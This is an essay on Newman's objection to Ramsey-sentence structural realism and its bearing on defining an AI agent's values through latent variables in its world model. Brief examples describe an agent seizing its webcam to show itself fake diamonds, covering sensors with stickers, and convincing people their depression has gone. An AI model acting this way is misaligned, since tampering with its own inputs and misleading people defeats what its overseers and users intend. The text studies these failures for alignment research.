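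Ordinary terms like "part of" don't fit neatly into either scheme. My thumb is part of my hand, some blood cells are part of my thumb, and some molecules are part of those blood cells. "Part of" seems to mean the same thing each time, but Ketland's framework requires three different relations, one observational, one mixed and one theoretical. He admits that this division is artificial. But if we treat "part of" as a single observation term, some "observational" sentences will be true because of facts about molecules, and a constructive empiricist would not require a theory to be right about those sentences.

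In the counter theory the choice makes a considerable difference. Keep "in" fixed and replace only "charged":

∃X ∀c [Clicks(c) ↔ ∃y (X(y) ∧ In(y, c))]

Nothing with the property X can be in a silent counter. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true if and only if each clicking counter contains something that is not in any silent counter. The neutron on the Moon no longer helps make the sentence true, and an empty counter that clicks because of a loose wire makes it false. But it doesn't matter whether the things in the clicking counters are charged.

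Ketland proves a matching theorem for this case. The Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that is right about both the observational and the mixed relations. He grants that this involves facts about unobservable things, but concludes that the change "achieves little", because the relations purely among those things still don't matter, apart from how many things there are. This seems too harsh. A constructive empiricist can accept the counter theory without believing there is anything in a clicking counter, so someone who asserts the Ramsey sentence with "in" fixed takes a position between empiricism and full realism. Del Din (2021), in *Some Model-Theoretic Remarks on the Ramsey Sentence*, likewise concludes that the approach can occupy such a position with some adjustments, though "structuralism" is then a poor name for it.

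The name fits poorly because the extra content comes from a relation that we understand before we have the theory, as Newman said it must. Zahar can't easily accept this. He holds that we can find out directly whether a relation holds only if we have access to everything it relates, and nobody has such access to a particle. So "in" has to become a variable too, which brings back the problem with the neutron.

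Ketland's proof also depends on letting the variables range over all sets, an assumption that *Ramsey sentence theorem (two-sorted)* (2012) makes explicit. The set that contains only the neutron has to count as a property, and the list that pairs the neutron with each clicking counter has to count as a relation. If only some sets counted, we could still carry the model's relations across to the real world, but the resulting sets might not count. Ketland thinks that a structural realist can avoid this result only by restricting the variables to natural relations and assuming from the start that nature has its own kinds.

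There is also some doubt whether the existence of all these sets is a matter of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman point out that, for theories with infinite domains, the argument uses strong assumptions from set theory, including that every infinite set has a set of all its subsets. In the 1920s it was unclear whether such assumptions belonged to logic or to mathematics. In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* (1921) they belong to neither, and on that view a purely structural claim would be empirical. This affects whether we should call the Ramsey sentence trivial, but it doesn't restore the missing information about particles, since anyone who accepts ordinary set theory for use in physics will also accept the arbitrary sets.

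### Does observational content rescue structural realism?

Worrall and Zahar reply that their critics overlook the fixed observation terms. In Zahar's view, Russell's mistake was to drop all observation terms once he had used them to infer the structure of the world. If we keep them, the same experiments can refute both a theory and its Ramsey sentence. Zahar adds that the two are equally simple and unified, so nobody could have a reason to prefer the full theory.

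This answers the claim that a Ramsey sentence tells us only how many objects there are. But Ketland's theorem already takes the observational content into account, and it implies that a constructive empiricist can accept the whole Ramsey sentence. In 2013, Ketland restated the objection as the near equivalence of structural realism and constructive empiricism. The testability of Ramsey sentences doesn't separate the two views, because van Fraassen also thinks that we can test theories.

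Zahar has a better argument against Demopoulos and Friedman, about what "observational content" means. If it means the particular facts that people can establish by looking, such as that this piece of copper conducts and so does that one, then the Ramsey sentence of the copper theory goes well beyond it, because no list of pieces implies that there are no others. If it also includes generalisations, then "All copper conducts" is part of it, and the charge that the Ramsey sentence follows from the observational content amounts to saying that the Ramsey sentence follows from itself.

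The first half of this is right, and it would matter to an empiricist who believed only in recorded observations. But van Fraassen's empirical adequacy covers all observable things, including those that nobody ever examines, so if he accepts the theory, he already accepts that all copper conducts. The second half amounts to a concession, because if the Ramsey sentence follows from something the empiricist believes, a structural realist who asserts it hasn't gone any further than the empiricist.

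Structural realists also want to say that some theories get the structure of the world right and others get it wrong. On a rival to the counter theory, a counter is *silent* if and only if some charged particle is in it. The two theories contradict each other about every counter. Yet the rival's Ramsey sentence is also true, since we can pair the neutron with the silent counters instead of the clicking ones. The philosopher Jane English proved more generally in 1973 that Ramsey sentences can't contradict each other if they are compatible with all the observational facts.

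Zahar accepts English's result and a related one by Hilary Putnam. Putnam considered an ideal theory, one that yields every correct observation report and no incorrect ones. Zahar shows that, under some assumptions about the size of the world, the Ramsey sentence of such a theory is true. He welcomes this because it means the ideal theory's structure exists in the world. If two ideal theories describe different structures, the world has both, just as a mathematician can give one set both an algebraic and a topological structure.

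For the counters, this means that the world has both the structure in which particles go with clicks and the one in which they go with silence. Few self-described realists would be happy with that. Zahar, drawing on Henri Poincaré and Albert Einstein, proposes that we take only the most unified theory to describe the real structure of the world. Kepler's ellipses are then real, and the complicated curves that the planets would follow around a stationary Earth are not. Unity may well be a good guide, but both Ramsey sentences are true, so someone who says that only one of them gives the *real* structure believes something that neither expresses. Zahar also says that the most unified theory picks out the natural kinds, which adds considerably to a view that began with Ramsey sentences alone.

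According to *Relational Observables, Quiddities, and Structural Realism* (2025), the identity of anything observable depends on its place in a larger structure of possibilities and necessities. If so, the argument stops at an earlier step. We can't write down the Ramsey sentence, because we can't keep the observable part fixed while we replace the rest with variables. This blocks Ketland's proof, which matches the two parts of the world separately. But it relies on a substantial theory of what observable things are. A constructive empiricist who thinks we can recognise a click without such a theory has no obvious reason to accept that theory.

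Newman's objection is less of a threat to Carnap's use of Ramsey sentences, because he wasn't defending realism. He wanted an account of theories that both realists and their opponents could accept. Friedman (2011), in *Carnap on theoretical terms*, argues that this is why Newman's problem is no problem for Carnap, even though Friedman co-wrote the 1985 paper that made the charge. If a Ramsey sentence is nearly equivalent to the claim that the theory is empirically adequate, that is a problem for Worrall but roughly what someone seeking neutrality would want.

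Votsis argues in defence that a structure found by observation is informative. This is true of the delay between the two counters, but the information is only about clicks. To draw conclusions about the particles, he needs Russell's assumption that unobservable causes mirror their effects, which isn't part of the Ramsey sentence.

Votsis is more persuasive when he asks whether anyone can do better at singling out the intended relation. Demopoulos and Friedman say that only a background theory can tell us which relation a theoretical term is meant to name. They take this idea from Quine, but Votsis points out that Quine also thought the words of the background theory need to be interpreted by a further theory, and so on without end. If Quine is right, full realists can't single out the intended relation either. Demopoulos and Friedman were unsure whether Newman's argument counts against realism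 in general. Votsis concludes that unintended interpretations are an obstacle realists have to accept.

A structural realist can perhaps accept that many different things would fit the Ramsey sentence, because it only requires that something fits. This is harder to accept for anyone who wants to define a word by its role, as Lewis did. Once we add the law about the delay, we can test the counter theory every second, and it might pass every test. But if "clicks" is the only term we hold fixed, any unobservable thing could still be the one we call "charged".

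## How can an agent's values be defined by a place in its predictive model?

Economists and AI researchers describe what an agent wants using a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. To write down a utility function, we first have to decide whether outcomes are the agent's observations or states of the outside world.

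Observations are easier to work with, because they always reach the agent in the same form. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power, maximizes a reward signal among its inputs. But an agent that cares only about its inputs may do best by tampering with them. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page from a website about making AI systems pursue what people intend, gives the example of an agent that wants its webcam to show diamonds. The agent can take control of the webcam and show itself pictures of diamonds instead of making any.

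People seem to care about more than their observations. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) wrote that he wanted his dogs to be happy and believed they were, although they were in the kitchen, where he couldn't see or hear them. He was relying on his mental model of the house. He proposed that artificial agents should work the same way, by first learning a model of their environment and then computing utility from the model's variables, including the ones they can't observe.

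The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model, and so can't refer to the model's variables by name. Hibbard used descriptions instead. In his toy example, the environment has three hidden yes-or-no variables, s, r and v, and the agent observes s and v. Its utility is 1 when one of its actions matches "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise. Once the agent has learned a model with three such variables, the description picks out r, whatever name r has in the model. The agent can overwrite its own observations, but this would only lower its utility, because it has to see s to predict r, which always copies the value that s had one step earlier.

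This is very close to Lewis's way of defining theoretical terms, and it has the same weakness. Hibbard admitted that the learned model might contain no unobserved variable that fits the description, or several. The agent would then fail, or keep learning in case a better match appears. He thought that designers of agents for the physical world would know enough about it to write descriptions that work.

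### Diamonds before and after nuclear physics

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to program an agent with unlimited computing power to make as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it has a precise definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is one whose nucleus has six protons. If the problem is still hard, the complexity of human values isn't the reason.

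In an example from Arbital, programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their agent's model represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four others of type 6. Later the agent discovers that atoms have parts and adopts a better model, which has protons and electrons but no type-6 objects, so the old utility function has nothing to count.

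De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis ("ontology" is his word for a model). Such a crisis can happen without a revolution in physics. *Embedded Agency* (2019) mentions these crises in connection with agents that use several models at once whose contents don't match perfectly, such as one with tables and chairs and a more detailed one. According to Arbital, a practical agent can be expected to face the problem as soon as it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

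Forbidding the agent to change its model makes things worse. Suppose it may only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms. Arbital predicts that the agent will explain the results of quantum experiments by supposing that a giant computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the nonexistent world that contains this computer.

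We would ordinarily say that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons and their electrons all along. One suggestion on the page is to search each new model for a structure instead of a name. The program would look for things made of six smaller things of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third. Each would be bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron by sharing members of the first kind. A chemist would recognize the three kinds as electrons, protons and neutrons. The description doesn't use those words, so the program can repeat the search whenever the model changes. The description resembles a Ramsey sentence whose fixed terms are "made of", "near", "bound" and the numbers.

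Carbon-14 has eight neutrons, so it doesn't fit this description, but Yudkowsky counts it as carbon because he allowed any number of neutrons. Arbital compares such cases to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. We may know all the facts about its brain and still have to decide how much to care about the animal.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment on the page that nobody should specify values by hand in this way. He argued that an agent could learn what "programmer" refers to from its perceptions, and that the same learning process would find the new referent when the agent's model of physics changed. This is a good argument against hand-written definitions, but it treats perceptions as the fixed terms and works only if they single out one thing in the new model.

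### Valuing a latent variable

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed out that people's values have this problem too. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem*, summarizes his claim as "Human values are a function of latent variables in our model of the world." A latent variable is one we don't observe but that helps explain what we do observe. The pointers problem is to say what these variables correspond to in the world, or in someone else's model of it.

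Demski uses depression as an example. Suppose that five symptoms tend to occur together. We need 31 numbers to give the probability of every combination of five yes-or-no symptoms. We need only 11 if we add a hidden variable, "depressed", and assume that the symptoms are independent of each other once we know its value. That is a good practical reason to use the variable. But many psychologists think that depression is really a set of conditions that reinforce each other, with no separate underlying cause. People who adopted the variable because it was convenient may still care about it for its own sake and want to be rid of depression.

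An AI system might model each of the separate conditions that we group together as depression, but have no variable for depression itself. It should be better than we are at helping, but its model has no such variable to reduce. It could try to convince people that their depression has gone, which is not what they wanted, or it could fall back on the human model and lose the benefit of its better understanding. People who have built their moral lives around keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy face a similar problem if they learn that there are no ghosts. They might keep their rules about honesty and family, drop everything they had justified by ghosts, or try to work out what they would have valued anyway. Demski thinks they might not trust their own first reaction.

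Wentworth suggested translating the values from one model into the other as faithfully as possible. Demski replied that there may be no good translation, and that the system should then recognize the failure instead of using the least bad one. He would rather ask whether, according to people's own beliefs, the system's estimates track what they care about. We might trust an expert to judge how depressed someone is better than we can, even if we can't follow the expert's theory. This gives us a reason to rely on the expert, but it doesn't tell us what the expert is tracking.

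### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc worked out a translation in detail for a simple kind of model, the finite state model, which has a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model enters a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent makes an observation with probabilities that depend on the new state. For a model with n states, each action x has an n × n transition matrix Tˣ, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of going from state j to state i. The output matrix A gives the probability of each observation (row) in each state (column).

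His example is an agent in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to move past either end. It sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

De Blanc looked for a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility of the old states under that distribution. He required φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one.

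In terms of Ramsey sentences, he replaced the names of the states with variables. The old model then amounts to the claim that there are four things such that "move right" leads from the first to the second, from the second to the third, and so on, and that the agent sees "right end" in the fourth. The agent's goal is to be in the fourth. No four states of the new model fit this claim exactly, so he needed a measure of how closely they fit.

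For this he added a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. (He wrote it φ⁻¹, although it need not undo φ.) To predict what action x does in the new model, we can translate the new state into old states with φ, use the old model to predict the result, and translate back with ψ. If the maps are good, ψT₀ˣφ will be close to T₁ˣ. We can also use the new model to predict the old one, and each model should predict the other's observations.

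To measure closeness, he used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions p and q it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

which is zero if they are the same, and becomes very large if q gives a tiny probability to something that is likely under p. For matrices, we add up the divergences of the columns. The maps should make this total as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

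(The published formula has an extra matrix in each of the two output terms. This must be a slip, because the sizes of the matrices don't match, and the text describes the version above.)

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none is left. This can end at a local optimum, where no small change helps but a very different pair of maps might score better. His program found several of these. The best φ from ten runs was:

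| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end of the new corridor maps to the matching end of the old one, and the new middle location is split about equally between the two old inner ones. The right end of the new corridor therefore gets utility 1 and every other location gets 0, as most people would expect.

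This was an easy test because the agent sees "right end" in exactly one location in each corridor. D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) is therefore zero only if φ matches the two right ends and sends nothing else to the old one. The observations alone determine where the utility goes, and de Blanc could have stated the goal as an observation. A goal of standing in the third of the four locations is a better test, because the second location looks the same. With this goal, the table gives utility 1 to the fourth of the five locations and about a half to the middle one, so the agent would stand one step from the right end, which also seems reasonable.

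The models fit poorly in the middle. If we translate the new middle location into the old model and back, we return to it only 28% of the time. Moving right from there always takes the agent to the fourth location, but the prediction made through the old model gives that location a probability of only 36% and the right-hand end a probability of about half. Some misfit is inevitable when the corridors differ in length. De Blanc's total measures how closely the models fit. Unlike Lewis with his imperfect realizers, though, he set no limit beyond which the agent should give up. He described the method as ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models.

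He also wrote out both corridors by hand, whereas agents now usually learn their latent states from data, and designers want these states to do different things. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, lists six purposes, including prediction, planning and memory, and notes that a state can be good enough for predicting observations but leave out distinctions that matter for choosing actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls a latent state control sufficient if an agent can do as well with it as with its whole history, and stresses that the latent state need not match the underlying state of the world one to one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, set a stricter standard that resembles de Blanc's. A faithful model keeps all the information about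 the state, and the next latent state it predicts agrees with the one it infers after the world has changed. They tested three systems on simple control tasks such as swinging up a pole on a cart. Two of the systems could succeed from images even though their latent predictions went wrong within a few steps. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) adds that a latent state may keep exactly what the training objective requires and drop the physical variables that a person would use to judge a prediction. If someone's values depend on a dropped variable, no map can find it in the learned model.

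### Telling right from left

De Blanc's fixed terms are the agent's possible actions and observations. He assumed that these stay the same when the agent's model changes, and called them "fixed properties of our agent's embodiment". When he said that labels are irrelevant, he meant only the labels of the hidden states.

We can see what the fixed terms contribute by removing them. Suppose both ends of the four-location corridor look alike, so the agent sees a wall at either end and no wall in between. Suppose also that the actions are unnamed, and we know only that there are two. We can then reflect the corridor by swapping location 1 with 4, location 2 with 3, and one action with the other. This turns every fact about the corridor into another fact about it. For example, the fact that one action leads from 3 to 2 becomes the fact that the other leads from 2 to 3. The reflection is therefore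 an isomorphism from the corridor to itself.

So whatever we can say about location 4 in terms of walls and unnamed actions is also true of location 1. "The location with a wall where one of the actions has no effect" fits both, and adding more detail of this kind won't tell them apart. The search for a best map would have the same problem. If the actions have no names, the search has to match up the actions of the two models as well as their states. If a solution sends the new right end to the old right end, then reflecting the old corridor and swapping its actions gives another solution with exactly the same total, but the utility now goes to the left end.

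Newman's argument relied on the freedom to invent new relations among any objects. In the corridor we have kept the real relations between locations, but nobody can tell two of the places in the pattern apart even so. Lewis would compare "the right end" to "the moon of Mars", which fails to pick out one thing because Mars has two moons. This ambiguity arises inside the model, before we ask whether several things in the world might fit it.

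If the actions have their names again but the two ends still look alike, the right end is the only state that "move right" leaves unchanged. "Move right" leads from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4, and an agent already at 4 stays there. The right end is also the only such state in the five-location corridor, so this description identifies the goal there exactly, without any search for a best fit. Different observations at the two ends would also be enough, even if the actions had no names.

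The result then depends on what the names are connected to. If a mechanic crosses two wires so that the command "move right" drives the agent left, the agent learns a new model from experience, finds the one state that "move right" leaves unchanged, and goes to the left end. De Blanc leaves open what to do when someone replaces an agent's sensors or motors. Zhu likewise assumes a fixed set of observations and actions for simplicity, and suggests adding a variable for the agent's body to cover other cases.

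Symmetries like the reflection are common in the problems that researchers use to train agents. *Symmetry Learning for Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states the condition for one as

T(f(s), g(a), f(s′)) = T(s, a, s′)

where T is the probability of going from state s to state s′ after action a, and f and g exchange states and actions. (The exchange of actions may depend on the state.) On a grid with a left-right symmetry, going east from the square (2, 1) is equivalent to going west from (4, 1). *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) gives the example of balancing a pole on a cart, which is the same task in a mirror. Treating equivalent cases as one can save an agent from learning the same thing twice. The definition also requires equivalent cases to have equal rewards, so if only the right end of a corridor gave a reward, the reflection would not count as a symmetry.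 This doesn't help us to define the agent's goal, because we would have to know already which end has the reward.

Models with more detail often have fewer symmetries. If the corridor had a visible door in its second location, we could describe the right end as "the end farther from the door", even with no names for the actions. The structural description of diamond also has a symmetry, because it requires six things of the second kind and six of the third and includes nothing else to distinguish them. The description fits just as well if we exchange protons and neutrons throughout. This makes no difference to someone who wants diamonds, since the same atoms count as diamond either way. Someone who wanted protons would have to add a further detail, such as that protons attract electrons and neutrons don't.

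## Does Newman's objection carry over to values defined in this way?

Newman was writing about physics, but his objection applies wherever someone defines a thing only by its pattern of relations. Hibbard and de Blanc come close to defining what an agent values in this way. The argument against such a definition has three premises:

1. What the agent values is whatever plays a certain role in its predictive model.
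2. The role consists of probabilistic relations to observations and to other latent variables.
3. If the model's predictions hold and there is some spare randomness in the world, some contrived variable plays the role.

If all three are true, the definition determines little beyond the predictions. This argument is inferred from the works described so far, but none of them contains it.

The argument assumes that we already know the agent's model and which of its variables the agent values. In practice we may not know this. Demski cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong, who argued that too many utility functions fit whatever we observe of a person, even if we consider only simple ones. Here we suppose that someone has solved that problem, so we know that the agent values the variable "diamond" in its model, and we want to know what in the world this variable corresponds to.

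### A diamond and a wheel

Suppose a closed box contains a diamond with probability 1/2. Two sensors examine it. Each is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a diamond, and their errors are independent. If there is a diamond, both sensors read positive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If there is none, they both read positive with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. After two positive readings, the probability of a diamond is therefore 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 81/82. The other cases work in the same way:

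| Readings | How often they occur | Probability of a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 41% | 81/82 |
| One of each | 18% | 1/2 |
| Both negative | 41% | 1/82 |

Someone in the next room can see the readings but not the box. She spins a wheel that stops at "yes" or "no", which she has set so that "yes" has a probability of 81/82 after two positive readings, 1/2 after mixed ones and 1/82 after two negative ones.

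The wheel's verdict now has the same joint distribution with the readings as the diamond. For example, two positive readings and a diamond occur together with probability 0.41 × 81/82 = 0.405, and so do two positive readings and a "yes". The wheel stops at "yes" half the time, each sensor matches the verdict 90% of the time, and the two readings are independent given the verdict. If the role of "diamond" consists of these facts, the wheel's verdict plays it perfectly.

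But the wheel is often wrong about the box. If the probability of a diamond is p, the wheel is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². The first term is the chance that there is a diamond and the wheel stops at "yes", and the second is the chance that there is none and it stops at "no". The sum is about 0.976 when the sensor readings agree and 0.5 when they don't. Overall, the wheel is right about 89% of the time, slightly less often than either sensor alone. A second wheel, set in the same way but spun separately, would also match the first only 89% of the time. We can add as many wheels as we like, and each will fit the role.

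### Why some variable always fits

Probability theory has a standard result that covers every case of this kind. It appears in Olav Kallenberg's textbook *Foundations of Modern Probability* as the transfer theorem. Let L stand for all the latent variables in the agent's model and O for all its observations. Let O\* be the actual observations, and suppose that the predictions hold, so O\* has the same distribution as O. Finally, let U be a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, that is independent of O\*. Then there is a function f such that

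L\* = f(O\*, U)

has the same joint distribution with O\* as L has with O. Roy (2015), in *The continuum-of-urns scheme, generalized beta and Indian buffet processes, and hierarchies thereof*, gives the full statement.

If L is a single yes-or-no variable, we can write f down. Let p(o) be the probability, according to the model, that L is "yes" when the observations are o. Let L\* be "yes" whenever U is less than p(O\*). Then

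P(L\* = yes and O\* = o) = p(o) × P(O\* = o) = P(L = yes and O = o)

which is what we need. The wheel works like this, with U as the place where it stops.

When the model has several latent variables, we can choose a value for the first in this way, then choose one for the second using the model's probabilities for it given the observations and the first value, and so on. One random number is enough, because we can use different digits for different variables. The contrived variables then have the right relations to each other as well as to the observations, so adding latent variables to the role doesn't prevent the construction.

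Ketland proved his theorem about Ramsey sentences in a similar way, by carrying a model's relations across to real objects. Here we carry the model's probabilities across to the real observations, which stay fixed. Sinander (2026), in *Not Strassen's theorem*, stresses the same constraint in a problem from economics. Economists often ask what someone could come to believe about an uncertain state of the world after receiving a signal, and some answer by citing a theorem that lets one choose both the signal and the state. Sinander objects that the state is given and can't be replaced with another variable that merely has the same distribution. He proves the result that economists need, and one version of his proof uses the transfer theorem. The construction therefore works even when one of the two variables is fixed, as an agent's observations are.

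### Spare randomness

Just as Newman's objection assumes that there are enough objects, the transfer theorem assumes that the random number U exists. Sinander calls a probability space "rich relative to" a variable if it also contains a uniformly distributed variable independent of that one. He notes that economists rely on such conditions all the time, usually without stating them.

Mathematicians can always add the missing randomness by extending the original probability space with an extra dimension for the new variable. Rigo and Thorisson's *Transfer Theorems and Right-Continuous Processes* proves the theorem this way in a few lines. The extension is harmless if we only want to calculate. But premise 3 is about the world, and extending a probability space doesn't add a source of noise to the world.

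The world probably contains a suitable source of noise. According to *Generalized Engression Models* (2026), any real-valued noise will do if no single value has a positive probability, because we can convert it into a uniform random number. Thermal noise in a distant wire would be enough, provided it is independent of the sensors. Even coin tosses come close to a probability of 81/82, or about 0.9878. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and if we count 1,012 of them as "yes", the probability of "yes" is about 0.9883.

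Whether a deterministic world escapes the objection depends on what the probabilities mean. If they express the agent's uncertainty, the objection only requires something the agent can't predict and considers unrelated to the readings, such as the last digits of a stranger's phone number. If they are frequencies, we don't need any randomness. Suppose there are 8,200 boxes, and the readings occur exactly as often as the table predicts. Then 3,362 boxes have two positive readings, and another 3,362 have two negative readings. We can choose any 3,321 of the first group, any 41 of the second, and any half of the boxes with each kind of mixed reading. These 4,100 boxes stand in the right statistical relations to the sensors, whether or not they contain diamonds. This is very close to Newman's original argument, since it requires only enough boxes and the freedom to group them as we please.

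The theorem has some technical conditions. Rigo and Thorisson found a counterexample to a more general version that Thorisson had published in a textbook. In it, two variables have to be equal, but they take their values from sets that have no members in common and are so irregular that they don't have a well-defined length. Nothing like this can happen with a finite number of possible readings and latent values.

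### Adding actions

An agent that acts might learn more about what is really there than the person at the wheel, who only watches. The agent in de Blanc's corridor of four locations can move left or right, and its model includes the effects of these actions. Suppose it starts at the left end and logs its moves and readings. We can calculate a number from the log by starting at 1, adding 1 for each move right and subtracting 1 for each move left, but never going below 1 or above 4.

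This number meets every condition the model places on the agent's location. "Move right" takes it from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4, and leaves it at 4 once there. The agent sees "right end" exactly when the number is 4. All this would be true whatever moves the agent chose. We don't need a wheel here because the agent knows where it started and its moves never fail, so nothing is left to chance. Even if the agent didn't know where it started, it could work out its location after one move. If it sees no end at first, it must be at the second or third location. If it then moves right, it will see the right end only if it started at the third.

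As long as the model is correct, the number always equals the real location, whereas the wheel often doesn't match the diamond. But the number and the location are still different things. If a mechanic disconnected the agent from its motors and sensors and connected it to a simulator of the corridor, the log would continue as before, and the number could reach 4 while the agent sat in a workshop. So an agent that is supposed to reach the right end might satisfy the description of its goal without going anywhere.

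The construction is stranger if moves sometimes fail, for example because the floor is slippery. We then have to choose the locations at random after we have all the readings, because a later reading is evidence about where the agent was earlier. The contrived "location at noon" may therefore depend on what the agent saw at one o'clock. The construction wouldn't work if the role also required the agent's location at noon to be settled by noon, but that requirement goes beyond a list of probabilities.

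In 1988, Hilary Putnam made a related argument that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for passing from one to the next, and de Blanc's corridor is an automaton with inputs and outputs. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains that the argument needs the rock never to be in exactly the same total state twice, which Putnam thought radiation from natural clocks guarantees. We can then divide the rock's history into intervals and label each one with the state that the automaton would be in at the time. Putnam began with automata without inputs or outputs and later extended the argument to those that have them. The log is harder to dismiss than the rock, because we fix the rule for calculating the number in advance and it works for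 every sequence of moves.

### Three different failures

The wheel and the log show that several things in the world can play the same role. This problem is easy to confuse with two others.

A model can contain a symmetry, like the reflection of the corridor, so that even someone who knows everything in the model can't say which variable we mean. This problem doesn't depend on what exists outside the model. The diamond example doesn't have it, because its model has only one latent variable, but the wheel still plays the same role.

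There can also be rival models that make the same predictions. Suppose the sensors are right with probabilities a and b instead of 90% each. The readings will be just as before if

(2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 0.64

because the two sensors then still agree 82% of the time. One solution is a = b = 0.9. Another is a = 1 and b = 0.82, which makes the first sensor infallible and the latent variable identical to its reading. An agent that had learned this second model and valued its latent variable would in effect value a positive reading on the first sensor. The wheel gave us two things that fit one role, whereas here there are two roles, and the readings don't favour either.

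De Blanc expected an old and a new model of the same reality to resemble each other, because each should resemble that reality. The two sensor models are a counterexample, at least for their latent variables. They make identical predictions, but if the first model is true, its latent variable matches the second model's in only 90% of cases.

Rival models can also arise by accident. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) considers an environment in which one variable occasionally changes at random. These changes might happen to match some function of the agent's actions and observations, and the agent would then learn a model in which the variable depends on that function. Such a coincidence should disappear as the agent collects more data, but more readings from the same two sensors would never distinguish the model with a = 0.9 from the model with a = 1.

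### Is a role only a set of probabilities?

Premise 2 is the easiest to reject. Lewis's definitions could hold fixed the meaning of any word we already understand. If the role of a diamond includes being made of carbon and being inside the box, the wheel doesn't qualify. But the designer then has to get "made of" and "inside" into the agent's model with their ordinary meanings. If they are also latent variables defined by their probabilities, we can contrive substitutes for all of the terms together.

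Adding observations doesn't rule out contrived variables, but it can make them match the diamond more closely. Suppose we add a third sensor, which is also right 90% of the time. It agrees with the wheel in only about 81% of cases, so the wheel no longer fits. But we can set a new wheel according to all three readings, and that one will fit the larger role. The new wheel is closer to the diamond, matching it about 95% of the time. As the readings leave less doubt about the diamond, contrived variables can differ from it less, and if the readings left no doubt, every realizer would agree with it. Redundancy among observations is therefore a promising remedy, at least for latent variables that affect many observations.

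Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, gives a more general reason to reject premise 2. He thinks Newman's and Putnam's arguments make the same mistake. In his view, a claim that two things share a structure makes sense only if each already has a structure, and we should also have some reason to expect a match, such as a mechanism that produces it. One could invent an ordering of the fractions that matches the order of the whole numbers, but this wouldn't convince anyone that the two have the same order. Putnam likewise makes up the rock's states to fit the automaton.

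Isaac's best example is the work of the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel on vision in cats. They knew that nerves carry a map of the visual scene from the eye to the brain, but not which features of the scene made individual cells respond. They tried light spots, dark spots and various images without success. Then someone pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's field of view, and the cell they were recording fired. Because they understood how the nerves were connected, they had good reason to think that the cells' responses matched features of the scene before they knew which features.

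We understand the wiring of the box too. Light goes from the diamond to the sensors, while the wheel responds to the sensors. Anyone who can use this fact will exclude the wheel. Isaac's reply is convincing as an account of how scientists work, but Newman could accept most of it. He had said that we must know some relation directly, beyond the structure, and a known mechanism is such a relation. The reply gives a reason to include causal relations, or claims about what would happen if we interfered, in the role, but it doesn't defend definitions that mention only probabilities.

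### Does the agent need a realizer?

Premise 1 is false of some agents. An agent can value a variable in its own model and never ask what in the world plays the variable's role. To choose an action, it only has to calculate the probability of a diamond given each option. Suppose it can either put a diamond in the box or cover both sensors with stickers that make them read positive. Its model includes the diamond, the sensors and the wheel, and gives these results:

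| Action | Probability of a diamond | Probability that the wheel stops at "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Put a diamond in the box | 100% | 89% |
| Cover the sensors | 50% | 99% |

The agent puts a diamond in the box. The wheel gives it no incentive to do otherwise, because "diamond" and "wheel" are separate variables in its model and its utility function depends on the first. Hibbard's agent uses a description only to find the right variable in its learned model. It can then calculate with the variable itself.

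Psychologists have argued about a similar point for almost a century. In factor analysis, they explain people's scores on several tests by a hidden factor, such as general intelligence. For any finite set of imperfect tests, infinitely many variables have the required correlations with the scores, and the same people can rank differently on different variables. Edwin Wilson raised the problem in 1928, the year of Newman's paper, and Louis Guttman developed it in 1955. In *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy*, McDonald replied that factors are "uniquely defined but numerically indeterminate". On this view there is only one factor, and the tests leave us uncertain about where each person falls on it.

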